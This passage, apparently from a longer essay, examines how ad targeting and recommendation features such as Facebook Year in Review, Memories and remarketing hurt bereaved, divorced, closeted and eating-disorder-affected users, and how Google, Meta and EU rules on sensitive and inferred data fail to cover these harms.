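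A few apps did reveal the loss. BabyCenter sent advertising services the address of a page about grief and loss. What to Expect sent Google a blank in place of the user's stage, and the number 17 in a field that appears to record the week, only when the tester had logged a loss. From the app's code, Jo and colleagues suspect that the developers left the stage blank to keep the loss private and overlooked the week number. An advertising company could have worked out what the blank meant, but the researchers did not test whether any did. If the developers did leave the stage blank for privacy, they also withheld the information that could have stopped the pram advertisements.

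### Likes in place of happiness

Facebook's software hurt Eric Meyer without needing to infer anything about his life. Meyer, a web consultant, lost his six-year-old daughter Rebecca to brain cancer in 2014. That December, Facebook invited users to share a "Year in Review", an album of highlights with a default caption describing the year as great. In *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*, Meyer (2014) writes that he deliberately avoided making one. On Christmas Eve a preview appeared in his feed anyway, with a photograph of Rebecca and the words "here's what your year looked like!" The preview kept reappearing with different festive backgrounds.

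Shalby (2014) explains in *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'* that the feature favoured posts that had drawn a strong response, whatever the circumstances. This is a reasonable way to find a wedding or a good holiday, but in 2014 the Like button was the only one-click response on Facebook, so friends who wanted to comfort a grieving father pressed the same button as friends who enjoyed a beach photo. Meyer notes that it is hard for code to tell whether a picture has many likes because it is hilarious or heartbreaking.

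The feature's product manager, Jonathan Gheller, apologised to Meyer and said that the feature had been "awesome for a lot of people" but had brought Meyer grief. Both are probably true, but an average satisfaction score would mostly reflect the people who liked it.

ThinkUp, a service that reported on people's use of social media, made the same mistake with Meyer's family. It told him that his most popular shared link was the one to Rebecca's obituary, with a cheerful message that he must be doing something right. In *Well, That Escalated Quickly*, Meyer (2014) uses this example to answer readers who had blamed Facebook's error on young programmers with no experience of pain. He knew ThinkUp's founders and considered them among the most caring people he had met. Some readers thought he was too forgiving, and one argued that anyone planning to replay a whole year to every user should have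 thought of divorces and lost jobs.

A reader of Meyer's first post suggested that Facebook leave a post out of Year in Review if at least 10% of its comments contained words such as "sorry" or "condolences". This might have spared many bereaved users. It would probably not have helped another reader, whose Year in Review showed him with his wife of less than a year and the man she had since left him for. The photo was from the holiday where the couple met the man, so its comments presumably contained no condolences.

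A third reader, by contrast, felt that Facebook had erased her loss. Her mother had died in February, but her review began in April or May and she could not add the earlier months. These are unverified blog comments, but they show how a filter for sad posts could miss some painful pictures and remove others that people want.

Meyer proposed that Facebook leave the picture blank until a user wanted to see one, and that it ask whether the user wanted a preview at all, with an option never to be asked again. Neither change required Facebook to work out who was grieving. He met Facebook's design and content teams in the spring of 2015. In *A “Year in Review” Review* (Meyer, 2015), he praises that year's version as much more careful and respectful. He had advised the people who made it, and he judged its design without counting how many users it upset.

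### Former partners and the people around them

Like the holiday photo, pictures and messages that were happy at the time often become painful after a breakup. Pinter, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?*, interviewed 19 American adults who had come across upsetting material about a former partner on Facebook. Ten had seen it in On This Day, a feature that brings back old posts and is now part of Facebook's Memories. One man going through a divorce saw an old message in which his wife called him the best husband ever. The software had found a warm message from someone who was close to him when she wrote it.

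Measures of closeness can also mislead after a breakup. Researchers and platforms often estimate how close two people are from how much they communicate, how recently they did so and how many friends they share. Former partners can score highly on several of these. The score may accurately reflect their past relationship, but it doesn't reliably show whether they want to see each other online.

Facebook users can signal a breakup by blocking the other person, but a block covers only the accounts they name. One woman blocked her former husband, his family and their mutual friends. Around the time of the divorce, "People You May Know" still suggested relatives of the woman to whom his girlfriend was then married. The user shared no mutual friends with those relatives. The interviewers could not inspect the software, so it may have found them through data other than these relationships.

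Pinter and colleagues use the term "social periphery" for connections such as mutual friends, in-laws, groups, events and photographs that still link two people after they have removed each other. Eleven of the 19 participants had upsetting encounters in these shared spaces. One man's former boyfriend had unfriended him but later appeared in the comments under a mutual friend's picture. Another participant kept seeing posts about her former mother-in-law's blog, which covered her former husband's daily life and his wedding to someone else.

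Cutting every connection would stop more of these encounters, but most people do not want to. In earlier work the researchers cite, about 90% of people kept the online connections they had made to a partner's friends and family. Only four of the 19 participants had used Facebook's unfriend or block features, and seven were still Facebook friends with their former partner. When one woman removed her name from old family photographs, relatives thought she was angry with them. One man learned during his interview that he could block his former wife from his Facebook memories, but hesitated because it would "effectively erase 13 years of my life".

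Hiding content automatically could also make matters worse. Pinter and colleagues give the example of a mutual friend acting in a play. If Facebook hides the event because a former partner is going, the user misses the play. If it hides only the former partner's name, the two may meet unexpectedly at the play, which could be more upsetting than seeing the name online. They suggest that the event page could show the time and place first, and the guest list only to people who choose to open it. This still leaves the user with a decision, but gives them some warning.

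### Painful memories that people want

Lustig, Konrad and Brubaker (2022), in *Designing for the Bittersweet*, began with the idea of detecting upsetting memories so that Facebook could stop showing them. They changed their minds after interviewing 20 American users who had recently seen a memory connected with a difficult event. Fourteen said the memory had made them feel both good and bad, five said good and one said bad. One of the researchers worked at Meta, which has an interest in Memories being good for people, but the interviews contain plenty of criticism of the feature.

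Responses differed by life event. All five people who responded entirely positively had seen a memory connected with someone who had died. All five who had seen a memory connected with a breakup or divorce had mixed responses, and participants generally did not want to see former partners or estranged relatives. These groups are very small, but the difference makes sense. Someone who misses a dead parent can be glad to see a photograph of them, while seeing an unfaithful husband in a holiday photograph may spoil the memory of the holiday.

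A participant the researchers call Jeremy was having a hard time as a father when Facebook showed him a picture of his own father, who had died 18 years earlier. He cried as he went to sleep that night, but he also found the experience beautiful and felt that his father was telling him to keep going. A filter that hid photos of dead relatives would have spared him the tears but also taken away something he valued.

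Whether people welcomed a painful memory depended partly on whether they expected it. One woman, Dana, looked forward to watching a video about her late grandfather at a certain time each year but did not want to see it at other times. It also mattered where people were and what time of day it was. A picture of her dead mother distracted another woman for the rest of her working day, and several participants disliked seeing painful memories first thing in the morning.

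People's beliefs about the software also affected their reactions. Some were upset because they thought it had mistaken a painful memory for a happy one. Others were more forgiving because they did not see how Facebook could have known. One woman saw a picture of her father-in-law with her baby grandson, and only the family knew it was the last picture of the two together.

These preferences would be hard for Facebook to learn from behaviour. One participant shared a memory of her former husband because she was annoyed that Facebook had shown it to her, and her friends replied with laughing reactions. Other people shared memories because they treasured them, and a count of shares doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Facebook let users exclude particular people and dates, which would have helped with some unwanted memories, but none of the 20 participants knew about this option.

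Neither set of interviews shows how common these reactions are. Pinter and colleagues recruited only people who had been upset, while Lustig and colleagues recruited people who were still using Facebook and willing to answer a survey about a memory they had just seen. Their participants described friends who stayed away from Facebook for a month around the anniversary of a death, or deleted their accounts to escape the reminders. Those friends would have been less likely to see the survey. More than 90 million people a day were using Memories in 2018, so wrongly hiding a treasured memory from even one in a hundred of them would affect more than 900,000 people a day.

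A system that correctly detects a loss can also do harm by showing too much about it. Randazzo and Ammari (2025) interviewed 30 trauma survivors for *Kintsugi-Inspired Design*. They call recommendations that concentrate on the traumatic part of a person's identity "grief bubbles", and argue that these make it harder for survivors to fit the trauma into the rest of their lives. If a platform had inferred Anna's miscarriage and treated it as an interest, it might have replaced the prams with a stream of videos about miscarriage. Some might have comforted her, but she might also have wanted to look at something else.

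Some painful associations are too personal for any general filter to catch. Skiing and honeybees reminded Dana of her grandfather, and she did not see how Facebook could know that an advertisement for honey might upset her.

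## Harms from inferences about illness and sexuality

A platform can do harm even when its inference about someone's illness or sexuality is correct and up to date. An advertisement or recommendation can reveal something about a person to whoever sees the screen, or to the person before they are ready. The system can also put pressure on people by treating a vulnerability as an interest and repeatedly showing them related content, as when someone recovering from an eating disorder sees one diet advertisement after another. Wu et al. (2023) mention both risks, noting that such advertisements can reveal details of people's identity without their consent or make them question their self-image.

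Exposure and pressure need different remedies. If a pharmacy's advertisement says only "10% off", bus passengers who glimpse it on someone's phone learn nothing from it. Discreet wording doesn't reduce the pressure on the phone's owner, which is just as effective when nobody else can see the screen.

### What other people can see

*‘Outed’ by the algorithm* (University of Newcastle, Australia, 2026) summarises interviews that the university's Justin Ellis and his colleagues held with 20 LGBTQ+ adults aged 18 to 60. The researchers call it "algorithmic outing" when a platform infers someone's identity from what they like, follow or linger on, and then makes it visible through recommendations. This often happened in cafés, on public transport and at work, where other people could see the screen. To avoid this, some participants kept several accounts or browsed without reacting to anything.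 Browsing without reacting may not help much, since lingering on a post is also a signal.

How much an onlooker learns depends on how narrowly the platform shows the item. Suppose that 5% of the men in a city are gay, and that a dating advertisement appears in a given week on the phones of 30% of gay men and 1% of other men. Before anyone looks at his phone, the odds that a man is gay are 1 to 19. Someone who sees the advertisement there should multiply them by 30:

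odds after seeing the advertisement = (1/19) × (30% / 1%) ≈ 1.58

That is a probability of about 61%. If the platform showed the advertisement to all men equally, the probability would stay at 5%. The figures are invented, but they show why greater accuracy can make exposure worse, even though it would have helped Gillian Brockell after her stillbirth. The 39% who are not gay are also at risk, because a hostile relative is unlikely to calculate the probability.

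Bouma-Sims, Kumar and Cranor (2024) surveyed 114 closeted users of dating services in the United States and interviewed nine of them. Participants were strongly concerned about being seen by people they knew and about companies sharing their data for purposes such as targeted advertising. Some had been outed inadvertently. But a dating profile can itself out someone, so the study is better evidence that closeted people fear targeted advertising than that such advertising has outed them.

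Advertisers can also learn something the user never meant to tell them. In 2010 researchers from Microsoft and the Max Planck Institute set up Facebook profiles for gay and straight men and women and compared the advertisements each was shown. The Advocate's *Gay Facebook Ads Reveal Privacy Issue* (2010) reports that an advertisement for a nursing degree in Florida had neutral text but appeared only to the gay male profiles. A man who clicked on it gave the college good reason to think he was gay, and he had no way of knowing this.

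*XRay* (2014), a system for tracing which data trigger which advertisements, produced similar evidence from Gmail. It linked advertisements to test emails about depression, pregnancy, homosexuality, divorce and debt. Most of the advertisements were benign or even positive, although one for shamanic healing by telephone went to accounts containing an email about depression. Even a benign advertisement can expose private information about someone. For example, an insurer could quote higher prices to visitors who arrived through an advertisement aimed at people with cancer.

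*Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe* (2018) estimated what it would cost an attacker to identify people through the sensitive interests Facebook had assigned to them. At the time, advertisers could select people whom Facebook had labelled as interested in homosexuality. The researchers spent €35 to reach 26,458 people with advertisements based on sensitive interests. Assuming that a bogus prize offer would trick 9% of them into entering personal details on a website, a rate taken from other scams, they estimated that an attacker could have identified about 2,300 people for roughly 1.5 cents each. The paper points out that a government that outlaws homosexuality could use the same method.

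Facebook later removed "Gay pride" and other sensitive interests from its ad-targeting options. The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove Sensitive Ads. Here’s What It Left Behind* (2022) found that advertisers could still reach more than 13 million of the same users by choosing "RuPaul's Drag Race". The Markup also found companies using proxies like this, though its examples concerned race and politics.

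### Recommendations that arrive too early

Several Newcastle participants said the algorithm "knew" they were queer before they did. Some found this validating, and the recommendations helped people explore their identity in private. Others found it confronting or even frightening, particularly when it happened in public.

Such stories have become common in personal essays about TikTok. Heggestad argues in *Coming Out through Algorithms* that they overstate technology's role. They are also selective, just as the Target story leaves out women who received baby coupons by mistake. TikTok presumably shows queer videos to many people who scroll past and forget them, while someone who later comes out has good reason to remember them. The stories are therefore weak evidence of how well TikTok detects sexuality, but better evidence of how it feels to be sorted. A teenager whose feed suddenly fills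 with coming-out videos may feel labelled whether or not the label is right.

In *Representation, Self-Determination, and Refusal*, Sampson, Encarnacion and Metaxa (2023) interviewed 18 LGBTQ+ people about how they thought online advertising targeted them and how it related to their queerness and other identities. The participants' experiences were negative overall. They described the advertisements as stereotyped and tokenising, with little of the variety of queer life. They wanted better advertisements, but they also distrusted targeting itself, which tracked them continuously and without their consent. They raised the idea of a right to opt out entirely.

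These wishes conflict. An advertiser could make less stereotyped advertisements for a disabled lesbian in her sixties, but to deliver them only to people like her, it would need to know or guess all three facts about her. Sampson and colleagues argue that automated sorting can itself harm people's ability to form and define their own identities. If they are right, this harm can occur even when no one else sees the information, so rule-writers who think of sexuality as a secret to protect could easily miss it. The interviews record how people felt about being categorised, but do not show that it changed how they saw themselves, and 18 interviews are too few to show how common the feeling is.

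### The Netflix Prize lawsuit

In December 2009, four Netflix subscribers sued the company in federal court in California. One of them, a closeted lesbian mother from Ohio, sued as Jane Doe. Netflix had run a public contest to improve its recommendations, and The Advocate (2009) reports that it gave more than 50,000 contestants a dataset of 100 million film ratings. Each rating came with a date and a number in place of the subscriber's name.

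People could be identified despite the numbers. According to Proskauer's *Netflix Sued for Largest Voluntary Privacy Breach to Date* (2009), the complaint cited researchers who had identified individual subscribers. EPIC's *Netflix Cancels Contest over Privacy Concerns* (2010) summarises their finding that knowing how and when someone had rated six films was enough to identify 99% of the people in the database. A colleague who remembered Doe talking about six films could search for the one record that contained all of them, then see everything else she had rated.

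According to Courthouse News, the claims included unjust enrichment, public disclosure of private facts and breach of the Video Privacy Protection Act, a 1988 federal law that restricts the disclosure of people's video rentals. The plaintiffs wanted more than $2,500 for each of over two million customers, or more than $5 billion. They also asked the court to stop a second contest. Queerty's *Netflix Accidentally Told Everyone If You're Gay* notes that the data for that contest would have included ZIP codes, ages and genders, which would have made people even easier to identify. The complaint, as quoted in The Legal Examiner's *Your Netflix Queue*, described what would happen to Doe's livelihood if her sexuality became known, which suggests that she was suing more over the danger of being outed than over an outing that had already happened.

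Netflix cancelled the second contest in March 2010, after the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, also raised concerns. The company settled the lawsuit that month, so no court decided whether the release had broken the law.

The threat to Doe's privacy came from data that Netflix used for recommendations and then published, not from a recommendation itself. Anyone with a copy of the data could keep drawing inferences from it indefinitely. A recommendation usually reaches one screen, shows a guess rather than the behaviour behind it, and disappears when the company changes the software. Removing more detail from the data might have protected Doe, but it would not help someone whose television displays a row of gay romances in front of their family.

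In a separate suit that came closer to that situation, two subscribers objected that Netflix displayed their recently watched titles and "Top Picks" to anyone watching the same television, according to a court document from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An appeals court sided with Netflix in 2015, reasoning that the company had disclosed the lists to the subscribers, who could decide who else saw the screen. But subscribers don't choose which titles the software will put in "Top Picks" on a given evening.

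The harm in Doe's case had been foreseen. Congress had recognised in 1988 that viewing records are private, and the researchers had shown how to identify subscribers about three years before she sued. But it was still unsettled whether a law about identifiable people applied to data without names.

### Sleep apnoea and the advertiser's own list

Sleep apnoea is a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. A common treatment is a CPAP machine, which keeps the airway open with a steady flow of air. A man in Canada searched for these machines on Google while signed in to his account, and for up to a month he saw advertisements for them on unrelated websites, including a comic strip site. He complained that Google was using sensitive information without his consent. Such advertisements can also reveal information about his health to anyone who sees his screen.

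The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Use of sensitive health information for targeting of Google ads* (2014) describes the rules Google had against using health information to target advertisements. In its privacy policy, Google promised not to associate a cookie, the small file that lets a website recognise a browser, with sensitive categories such as health or sexual orientation when tailoring advertisements. None of its several hundred interest categories concerned health. It also prohibited advertisers from using health or medical information to build audiences.

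The advertisements got through using remarketing, which lets a business advertise to people who have visited its website. As with Facebook's tracking code, the business puts Google's code on a page, and the code adds each visitor's cookie to a list that the business controls. The business can then bid to show advertisements when the same browser loads another site that carries Google's advertisements. A list of visitors to a page about CPAP machines is close to a list of people with sleep apnoea, although it contains no health category. Google left each advertiser to work out whether its list complied with the policy.

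Google's rules covered such lists, so this was a failure of enforcement, not an unforeseen harm. The regulator's guidelines had also covered this kind of advertising since 2011. It concluded that Google had broken Canadian privacy law by not obtaining express consent.

Google's enforcement failed more than once. Google had already received complaints about the same advertiser and said that its reviewers would have judged the advertisements compliant. When the regulator first asked, Google denied that the man's browsing history had triggered the advertisements. It blamed a fault in the system that matches advertisements to the content of a page, and took steps to fix it. The regulator's staff tested this by searching for CPAP machines, opening 20 to 40 of the results and then visiting nine unrelated sites. They kept seeing CPAP advertisements for a week, the length of the longest test, even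 after restarting the computer. The advertisements were still appearing in a later round of tests. Google then investigated again and traced them to remarketing.

After Google stopped that advertiser's campaign, the testers saw CPAP advertisements from other sellers. Google then rejected all remarketing for the machines and agreed to clarify its policy, train its staff and improve its automated checks. It also began searching campaigns for terms such as "CPAP" and "sleep apnea", and for other topics it thought might be sensitive. These searches should work for the illnesses Google thinks of, but people with a rarer condition would still depend on somebody recognising the name of the device they use.

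Google found the cause after an outside body with legal powers had repeated the test and rejected the first explanation. Users' complaints and Google's own first investigation had not revealed it. The complainant had gone to that body only because he could not find a way to contact Google.

### Weight-loss advertisements and eating disorders

Ads can put pressure on a person even when no one else sees them. In *The Distressing Ads That Persist*, Gak, Olojo and Salehi (2022) interviewed 21 people with histories of dieting, disordered eating or stigma about their bodies. They recruited mainly from Reddit communities devoted to Intuitive Eating, an approach that teaches people to respond to hunger and fullness instead of following a diet. In interviews between December 2020 and March 2021, they showed participants a typical weight-loss ad and comic strips of possible responses, such as hiding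 the ad, reporting it or arguing in the comments.

Gak and colleagues blame three features of targeted advertising. The first is that personal data persist. One participant, aged 25, believed that advertisers were still reaching her through data from when she was 15 and her eating disorder was at its worst. She found it almost insulting that this still worked.

They also blame crude measures of relevance. Intuitive Eating rejects dieting, but its followers read about food and exercise and use the word "diet", so software could easily take them for dieters. One participant who liked some fitness videos that were neutral about body shape soon saw videos about losing belly fat. Another looked up stretching and got yoga for weight loss. An anonymous writer describes the same confusion in *Caught in the Algorithm* (2023), an article from the Canadian eating-disorder charity NEDIC. The writer had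 begun to suspect, correctly, that they had an eating disorder, and started seeing weight-loss advertisements a few hours after searching for a dietitian.

The third feature is design that encourages engagement, especially quizzes that promise a personal plan. One quiz asked a participant when she had last been at her ideal weight. She felt ashamed that she never had been, and thinks an advertisement like it led her to take up intermittent fasting. Another participant saw a targeted advertisement for weight-loss pills but was too young to buy them, so she got them through an older friend and had a physical reaction to them.

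Engagement is a particularly poor proxy for benefit here. People with anorexia often value their symptoms, which is one reason recovery is so hard. Anna stopped clicking on prams after her miscarriage, but someone relapsing into anorexia may want to click on more diet advertisements, finish their quizzes and come back the next day, and a ranking system will count all of this as success.

Participants tried to stop the advertisements, mostly without success. Hiding an advertisement did not remove others like it. One woman reported every weight-loss advertisement as offensive and thought she eventually saw fewer. Others could find no suitable reason on the reporting form, which could not record kinds of harm its designers had left out. One participant wanted to report that an advertisement made her uncomfortable without having to show that anything was objectively wrong with it.

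These interviews are better evidence that the advertisements caused harm than of how they were targeted. Participants were guessing why they saw the advertisements, and nobody measured delivery. Seventeen of the 21 were women, and their average age was about 26, so advertisers might have reached many of them just by targeting young women. The same doubt applies to a survey described in *Recovery in a disordered world*, an article from the British charity Beat. Of the 182 people surveyed, all with experience of eating disorders, 64% felt that harmful advertisements had targeted them personally. If everyone received the advertisements, they might hurt just as much, but limits on sensitive data would not stop them.

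These studies also cannot show how many people with eating disorders are harmed. Gak and colleagues chose communities that already discussed the problem, because people often don't notice harm that builds up from many small exposures. They borrow the term "slow violence" for this gradual harm. Their choice made the harm easier to describe, but it also means their participants are probably more critical of diet advertising than most people with similar histories. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) instead measured how Facebook delivered real problematic advertisements to users. It too found skewed delivery, but such data cannot show how an advertisement affected the person who saw it.

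Many people in Beat's research thought it was an oversimplification to say that advertising had caused their eating disorder, but they saw it as contributing to relapse and making recovery harder. A smaller group thought it played a more direct role, including one person whose disorder "spiraled" after they bought diet pills from a pop-up advertisement.

Some platforms have since written rules about weight-loss content. Pinterest banned all weight-loss advertisements in July 2021, four months after the interviews ended, which suggests that such a rule was not especially hard to write. These rules can be harder to apply. Jezebel reports that after TikTok restricted weight-loss advertising, the brand Beyond Body defended flagged posts by saying that none of them contained the words "weight loss". Ordinary posts cause the same difficulty. TikTok banned the hashtag #SkinnyTok after European regulators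 complained, but Michigan Public (2025) found that similar content was still easy to come across.

### Which topics count as sensitive

Health and sexuality appear on most lists of sensitive subjects in law and company policy. Such lists are less useful against advertising that puts pressure on people, because the harm depends on who sees the advertisement. In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) asked 16 queer attendees of an AI conference to look for harms in four kinds of system. The group that examined chatbots funded by advertising imagined a chatbot offering a casino promotion to a user who mentions a gambling problem, and steering someone in debt towards a predatory loan. They had half an hour for the analysis and no training in auditing.

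That suggests such harms are not especially hard to imagine. But the exercise made them easier to imagine, because the organisers' scenario already described a chatbot that used people's identities, relationships and mental health to choose advertisements. Their worksheet was also built on a framework they had illustrated with recommendations that out queer users. Participants examined no real product, and Pranav and colleagues did not compare the participants' answers with ordinary auditors' answers.

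*Sensitive Inferences in Targeted Advertising* asked more than 1,000 American adults how comfortable they were with 28 advertising topics, from eating-disorder treatment and gambling websites to bicycles. The answers fell along a spectrum, and no line separated sensitive topics from the rest for everyone. Few policy teams would list exercise as a sensitive subject, but one person Gak and colleagues interviewed said that exercise advertisements made her ashamed, and that the shame made it harder to tell whether she actually felt like exercising.

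## Why the written rules did not cover these harms

The software behind Facebook's feed, as Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes it, leaves out whatever breaks the company's standards and ranks the rest by predicted interest or engagement. Put simply:

item shown = the item with the highest predicted response among those not forbidden

The harm can depend on who sees the item, as Anna's pram advertisements showed, so a rule against it has to mention the person. Google, Meta and the European Union all have rules that mention the person, but they wrote them mainly to stop companies from exploiting, exposing or discriminating against people.

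### Google's list of hardships

Gillian Brockell's son was stillborn in November 2018. In April of that year, Google's *Personalised advertising* policy already barred advertisers from targeting people through "personal hardships", which included traumatic experiences. The policy's examples included bereavement products, divorce services and books about coping with divorce.

Google's policy did not keep pram advertisements away from bereaved mothers, because it restricted advertisers based on what they sold and whom they were trying to reach. A company selling memorials could not use Google's personalised advertising to target Brockell across the web, but a pram shop could, because prams are not a hardship product and the shop was looking for pregnant women. Google wanted to prevent advertisements that exploit people's struggles, which a pram shop is not doing if it doesn't know about a stillbirth.

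The health category has the same gap. Google's *Health in personalized advertising* lists "treatments for pregnancy and infertility" as an example, which the 2018 version did not, but it does not mention baby products. It also lists CPAP machines, the subject of the Canadian complaint about sleep apnoea. That example was already in the 2018 version and may well have come from that case.

A longer version of Google's *Personalized advertising*, from 2025, counted excluding people from an audience as targeting, and barred all targeting based on sensitive categories. Suppose a pram maker kept a list of customers who had told it about a miscarriage, and asked Google not to show them its advertisements. Read literally, the policy forbade this, whether or not Google would have enforced it that way. Exclusions are worth restricting because an insurer could use one to hide an offer from people with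 cancer, but the policy made no exception for those meant as a courtesy.

By mid-2026, Google had shortened the policy. Under Google's *Restricted targeting in Personalized advertising*, a business selling something in a sensitive category may not use its own customer lists or lookalike audiences. It may use Google's own audiences, because Google says it leaves sensitive signals out of them. A pram maker can generally use both kinds of audience. PPC Land (2026) counts 21 sensitive categories, and "relationship hardships" is still one of them.

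Google builds audiences for life events, such as moving house or getting married. A glossary by Opteo, which sells advertising software, adds starting a business and retiring, but none of its examples is a loss. This gives people some protection, because an advertiser cannot pick "recently widowed" from a menu. People also stay in these audiences for a fairly short time, so a wrong guess should lapse without anyone correcting it. Until then, a couple who call off their wedding could still see advertisements for florists.

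Google's *Personalized advertising* rule for businesses that use its advertising code on their own sites and apps comes closest to addressing inference. It bars these businesses from selecting ads using "inferred or actual sensitive information". The examples include health and sexual orientation but not bereavement or breakups. The list is explicitly open-ended, so Google could decide that the rule covers those too.

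### Meta's rules on wording and targeting

Meta's *Privacy Violations and Personal Attributes* policy restricts what an advertisement may suggest about the person reading it. An advertiser may write "Depression counseling" but not "Depression getting you down? Get help now." It may write "Gay dating online now!" but not "Are you gay?" The list of protected attributes includes health, sexual orientation and the reader's name, but pregnancy, bereavement and breakups do not appear on it.

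This rule covers only the wording of an advertisement and doesn't affect who sees it. If Meta shows "Gay dating online now!" mostly to gay men, the approved wording can out a man to a bus passenger who sees his screen about as easily as the forbidden question would. An advertisement showing only a pram and its price also complies, though it could reveal a pregnancy in the same way. Meta's page gives the same sentence about cancer treatment for a spouse as an example of both a forbidden and an acceptable advertisement, so the rule's writers may not have paid it much attention.

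Another policy, Meta's *Discriminatory Practices*, forbids advertisers from wrongfully targeting or excluding people by attributes that include family status and medical condition. The policy is designed to protect people who are treated unfairly, for example by never seeing a job advertisement. But Anna's trouble is that she sees the same advertisements as other women who seem to be pregnant, and the pram maker has not singled her out for her miscarriage.

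Meta also removed ad-targeting options such as "Chemotherapy", "Lung cancer awareness" and "LGBT culture", as announced in *Updating Meta's Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022* (Chen, 2021). It wanted to prevent advertisers from abusing options on topics that people "may perceive as sensitive". The privacy group EPIC responded in *Facebook to Limit Ad Targeting for 'Sensitive' Characteristics* (2021) that this fell well short of fixing Facebook's practice of targeting advertisements with personal data. The removals also did not change how Meta selects which users in an advertiser's audience see an ad.

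Meta's promise to keep sensitive topics in AI conversations out of its advertising is also limited because it covers only ads. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use these conversations to personalise other content too, but the exclusions that MacRumors (2025) lists, which include trade union membership, apply only to ad targeting. If Anna told Meta AI about her miscarriage, she should not see an ad because of it, but it might still affect which videos Meta recommends.

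Trade union membership is an unexpected entry on the lists of two American advertising companies, and probably comes from European data-protection law, which has long treated it as sensitive. That law protects facts that employers, governments or neighbours have used against people, and bereavement has rarely been used that way.

### European law on inferred data

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It bars companies from processing certain kinds of personal data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The list includes data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also includes genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

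Article 9 of the GDPR does not use the word "inferred", but the EU Court of Justice has read it broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online. The declarations had no field for sexual orientation, but they could include the name of an official's partner, from which a reader could often deduce it. The court held that this was enough to bring the data under Article 9.

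Two later rulings make it harder for advertisers to argue that a pregnancy estimate was only a guess, or that their software was only predicting clicks. In 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the court held that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 it decided that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even if it is only probable that the customer is the person who will take them. But almost any shopping basket supports some deduction about health, and the court has not said how probable a deduction must be to count as sensitive.

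Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act is stricter about advertising. Since February 2024, and some months earlier for the largest services, it has barred online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses the GDPR's Article 9 categories, even with the person's consent.

If Anna lived in France, she would have a good argument that the pram advertisements were illegal. Pregnancy is very likely health data, and the estimate that she was pregnant would still be health data after it became false. But the same argument would apply to the advertisements in April, when she was pregnant and tapping on them, so the law would have prevented the June advertisements by forbidding the targeting from the start. She would also have trouble proving her case, since the platform might have no pregnancy label for a regulator to find.

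Bereavement is not a special category of data under Article 9 of the GDPR. Data about a relative's death might reveal something about the mourner's mental health, since doctors can diagnose prolonged grief disorder, but most bereaved people do not have it. The GDPR does not protect the dead person's data either. Data about a miscarriage is health data about the woman who had it, but her partner, who may also be grieving, has a weaker claim to Article 9 protection.

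Breakups are not a protected category of data, but the Lithuanian case may incidentally protect some of the data around them. If the name of a current partner can reveal someone's sexual orientation, so can the name of a former one. A platform that used a former partner's name to choose advertisements might therefore break the rule on sexual orientation.

Other parts of the GDPR do not depend on these categories. Companies must take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, which could cover a pregnancy estimate that a company still holds after the pregnancy has ended. A company might answer that an estimated probability of 80% does not state that a woman is pregnant. People can also object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. Anyone has this right, including a widower or someone going through a divorce, but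 they have to know about it and use it, and it doesn't apply to Facebook's Memories.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. A leaked earlier draft would have limited Article 9 mainly to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, removing its protection from many inferences. The published proposal left this change out, so the court's broad reading would stand on that point. The proposal does add an exemption for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite the company's efforts to keep them out. Advertising companies might try to use this exemption for traces of pregnancy in their models. They would still have to remove the data they found or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent the data from affecting the system's output, presumably including the choice of a pram for Anna.

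### The cases against the rules

Most of the documented cases happened outside the EU, so the European rules in the table are those that would apply if the same thing happened in the EU now.

| Case | Rules at the time | Rules now | Still uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's pregnancy mailings (US, 2000s) | Platform rules did not apply, because Target used its own records | Some US states protect health inferences; the GDPR would usually require explicit consent | Much of the US |
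| Brockell's baby advertisements (US, 2018) | Google barred targeting through hardship, but not advertising baby products | Google's gap remains; the EU bans advertisements based on health profiling | Baby products after a loss, outside the EU |
| Meyer's Year in Review (US, 2014) | Advertising rules did not apply | Advertising rules still do not apply; bereavement is not in Article 9 | Old photographs shown to mourners |
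| Former partners on Facebook (US, reported 2019) | Advertising rules did not apply | Breakups are not in Article 9, though a partner's name may be | Memories and friend suggestions |
| CPAP advertisements (Canada, reported 2014) | Google's policy and Canadian privacy law both barred them | Google's policy names CPAP machines | Nothing on paper; the failure was in enforcement |
| Weight-loss advertisements (interviews, 2020–21) | Google barred body shaming in personalised advertisements | Some platforms restrict weight-loss advertising; the EU bans advertisements based on health profiling | Politely worded diet and exercise advertisements aimed at young women in general |
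| Outing by recommendation (Australia, 2026) | Google and Meta limited advertisers' use of sexual orientation | The same; the EU also bans advertisements based on inferred orientation | Recommended posts and videos in Australia |

Rules about advertising do not help Meyer or the people with former partners on Facebook, because nobody was advertising to them. In the EU, Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess foreseeable risks from their services, including serious harm to people's mental well-being. This duty applies to feeds and memories as well as advertisements, so it could cover a photograph of a dead child, but only if someone at the platform thinks of that risk during the assessment.

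The table also changes the earlier classification of some cases. Brockell's harm on Google's network was unreached, because Google had a rule about grief that did not apply to baby products. Meyer's harm looks unimagined, but only Facebook's internal records could confirm that.

### Failures of imagination and incomplete contracts

One explanation is that the rule-writers didn't think of these situations, which would be a "failure of imagination". Clarke, who coined the phrase, also described a "failure of nerve", which keeps people from believing a new technology is possible. Boyarskaya and colleagues think failures of nerve are now the smaller worry, because people expect AI to solve almost anything.

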